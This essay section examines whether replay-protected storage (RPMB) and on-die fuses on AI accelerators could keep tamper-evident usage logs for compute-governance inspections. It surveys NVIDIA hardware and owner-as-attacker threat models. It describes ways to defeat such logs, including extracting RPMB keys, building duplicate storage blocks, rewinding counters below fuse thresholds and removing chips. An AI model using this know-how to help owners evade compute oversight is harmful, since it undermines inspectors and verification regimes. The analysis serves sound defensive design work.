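A management controller usually stays on while the rest of the server is off, so it is available whenever an accelerator starts. Its software could keep one anchor over the logs of all eight accelerators. At eight updates a minute, the counter would last about 1,000 years. But the owner's administrators control the controller too, and the accelerators would have to rely on its security software as well as their own.

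### What NVIDIA's products contain

NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers with a built-in GPU for robots and other embedded products, come closest to an accelerator with an RPMB. NVIDIA's OP-TEE documentation lists RPMB support only for the AGX Orin series. The Orin NX, the Orin Nano and the newer AGX Thor do not have it. Even on AGX Orin, OP-TEE uses the ordinary file system by default.

Jetson also derives its key in a way that would not suit a usage log. AGX Orin derives the key from a fuse called OEM_K1 and the processor's identifier, not the storage chip's, so any storage chip with that key will work. The product's maker chooses OEM_K1 and can therefore compute the key. This is reasonable for a robot company that wants to keep thieves out, but if the company that burns the fuses also owns the accelerator, it can forge writes.

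The BlueField-3, a network card for data centres with its own processor, is a better precedent. According to NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE*, the card has a 4 MB RPMB on an eMMC chip, and NVIDIA programs the key during manufacturing. OP-TEE uses the block for a firmware TPM, the only trusted application the card supports. NVIDIA's user guide also lists a management controller and a 128 GB solid-state drive. The card therefore already has places to store both the anchor and the log.

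NVIDIA's *OP-TEE/fTPM*, a troubleshooting guide, shows an example card whose write counter stands at 326,463. A log with one record a minute would pass that figure in under eight months. According to the guide, a customer whose card has no RPMB key contacts NVIDIA, which supplies a software image that installs one. This would be dangerous for a usage log, because an owner could fit a blank storage chip, ask for the image and record the key as it crosses the board. Administrators also have to turn OP-TEE on in a start-up menu, so presumably they can turn it off.

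Data-centre accelerator boards seem to have no such block. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 PCIe lists an 8-megabit memory chip for the board's firmware, and secure boot with a chip called the CEC. NVIDIA described the CEC in a customer notice as an external root of trust, meaning a chip that helps verify the firmware. Because of a shortage, the company sold some boards without it. Those boards still refused outdated firmware but could not prove to others which firmware they were running. The GPU itself must therefore have some permanent record of the oldest firmware it may accept, probably in fuses, but that does not show that it has room for a log's counter.

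The security processor the log needs is easier to find. An answer in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* describes three small processors on the H100 die that take part in verified start-up. One of them might run the log software after a firmware update, if it could reach a suitable storage chip.

That storage chip could be a serial flash chip, like the ones that hold PC firmware. NVIDIA's *Security Framework* states that version 7.0 of its software for cars does not support RPMB on eMMC or UFS, and directs developers to a serial flash chip that supports RPMB. An accelerator maker could perhaps replace the board's firmware chip with one that has replay protection, though the leaked keys in PCs show that such chips need testing first.

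### The owner as the attacker

A phone thief has one device and limited time, but an accelerator's owner may have thousands of identical boards, spare parts to practise on and years to find a method. But to hide a large training run, the owner would have to alter many boards. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorized use of at least 10,000 chips, rather than to protect every chip.

Ansari argues for a similar standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for verification. For rules about an accelerator's future use, it instead proposes enclosures that disable the accelerator. A usage log only records the past, so a tamper-evident enclosure should be enough.

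Inspectors would need to open only a random sample of enclosures. Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of 10,000 boards and inspectors examine 50 at random. They have a 1 − 0.9^50 chance, or more than 99%, of finding at least one altered board. If the owner has altered only 100, they need to examine about 300 boards for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that an inspector recognizes an altered board on sight.

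The log design works against such an owner only if six things are true:

- The accelerator has a secret that survives power cuts and that nobody can extract.
- Nobody outside the accelerator and its storage chip knows the RPMB key.
- The storage chip is the one that the maker paired with the accelerator.
- The accelerator confirms each write before relying on it.
- The storage chip withstands an owner who has it for years.
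- A missing or broken storage chip stops the accelerator or comes to the inspector's attention.

### The secret and the key

Current hardware meets part of the first condition. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, every H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses during production. NVIDIA certifies the matching public key, so an inspector could check signed reports. The firmware would also need a secret from which to derive the RPMB key and the log key, and a maker could add one in the same way.

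An owner who reads the private key from the fuses can sign any report the inspector asks for, without attacking the log. Petrie's off-switch avoids this by keeping only public keys on the chip, which are useless to an attacker. An RPMB cannot work that way because its HMACs require a shared secret. The best available answer is to give each accelerator a different secret, so that extracting one compromises only one board.

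The RPMB key exists in two chips, and possibly in the factory's records too. In a treaty between rival countries, the inspecting side may suspect that the maker would give the keys to its own government. Baker and colleagues assume that designers, manufacturers and owners may all work together against the inspector. Both sides could watch the accelerator generate its secret internally and install the RPMB key, with no copy kept. That might work for new boards, but it wouldn't prevent someone from later extracting the key from the storage chip.

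### The right chip and confirmed writes

With an extracted RPMB key, the owner can build a duplicate block. The log key does not prevent this, because an old anchor still matches a duplicate whose write counter stops at the same number.

A coarse check with fuses does not solve the problem. If the accelerator blows a fuse every 10,000 writes, or about once a week at one write a minute, the owner can repeatedly rewind the duplicate by six days and never trigger the next fuse. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that parts refuse to work in new combinations, but a duplicate can report the original's identifier. The enclosure is therefore the main defence, because the owner has to open it to fit the duplicate.

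Confirmed writes are the easiest condition for a designer to satisfy, because the accelerator can read the anchor back after any write whose outcome is uncertain. A power cut can still leave the owner with two frames for one counter value, but in this log the owner gains nothing by choosing between them, since both count the same minute of use.

An accelerator's owner could also block every reply from the storage chip, but that would stop the owner's own hardware. The threat of denial of service therefore largely disappears, unlike on a phone, where blocking the replies locks out an innocent person.

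### Years in the owner's hands

The storage chip's resistance to physical attack is the condition with the weakest support. Researchers have extracted keys from some eMMC chips and made others accept forged writes. O'Gara and colleagues warn generally that existing counters and memories were designed for weaker attackers, and that using them to enforce AI rules would make them much more attractive targets.

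Without the log key, the owner can't forge a write that restores an old anchor. But on some chips it seems possible to restore one by turning back the write counter or building a duplicate of the block.

No published test seems to show that any storage chip on sale resists these attacks. Short product lives may help, because O'Gara and colleagues note that an attack method that takes years to develop may be obsolete when the next generation of accelerators arrives. This helps only if the new generation also uses a different storage chip, and makers of these chips change them less often than NVIDIA changes its GPUs.

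### When the storage chip is missing

If an accelerator works without its RPMB, the owner can escape the log by removing one chip. If it doesn't, an ordinary storage fault disables expensive hardware. If 1% of storage chips failed each year, an operator with 10,000 accelerators would lose about two a week, and would probably object to the whole system. A one-day grace period is not a simple fix, because without the RPMB, each restart erases the accelerator's record of having already used it.

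An outside authority can grant the grace period instead. The accelerator generates a nonce, and the authority signs a permit for that nonce and a limited amount of work. After a restart, the accelerator generates a new nonce, so the old permit no longer works. The authority also learns that the storage chip has failed and can send someone to inspect it.

Petrie's off-switch uses such permits all the time. Thousands of small circuits on the accelerator each start with an allowance of zero at power-on. Each circuit sends out a nonce, accepts a signed licence that raises its allowance, and lowers the allowance with every operation until it has to stop. The owner has no earlier state to restore. The authority's list of licences gives an upper limit on use, much like a log that records use in advance, except that the owner cannot access the list.

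This looks stronger than an RPMB wherever the two sides can accept it. It requires regular contact with the authority, although Petrie suggests making licences last for days and delivering them physically if the network fails. It also gives the authority the power to switch off every accelerator, which a country might refuse even if it would let foreign inspectors read a log.

Baker and colleagues list two further options that need no special storage. Accelerators could stay powered continuously and keep their records in working memory, with a running clock to show that nobody had restarted them. Inspectors could also compare the records with the total computing the owner's accelerators should have done. If the owner says that a cluster ran nearly all month, a rolled-back log would leave missing hours that the owner has to explain.

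For a new accelerator, the main alternative to the RPMB may be a larger set of fuses on the die. The accelerator could blow one fuse before each hour of use and one at each restart. The blown fuses would act as a counter, which, as Martin argued for phones, is enough to protect a log kept elsewhere. Five years would take about 44,000 fuses. Petrie expected to find far fewer unused on existing chips, but one of the later off-switch designs puts 10,000 in a single small circuit.

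The owner could not swap this counter for a duplicate or intercept its messages on the board. But Petrie warns that blowing a fuse depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might disable, so the accelerator would have to check that each fuse had blown before starting the next hour's work. An RPMB would mainly suit a maker that wants to add a log to an existing accelerator by changing only the board and the firmware.
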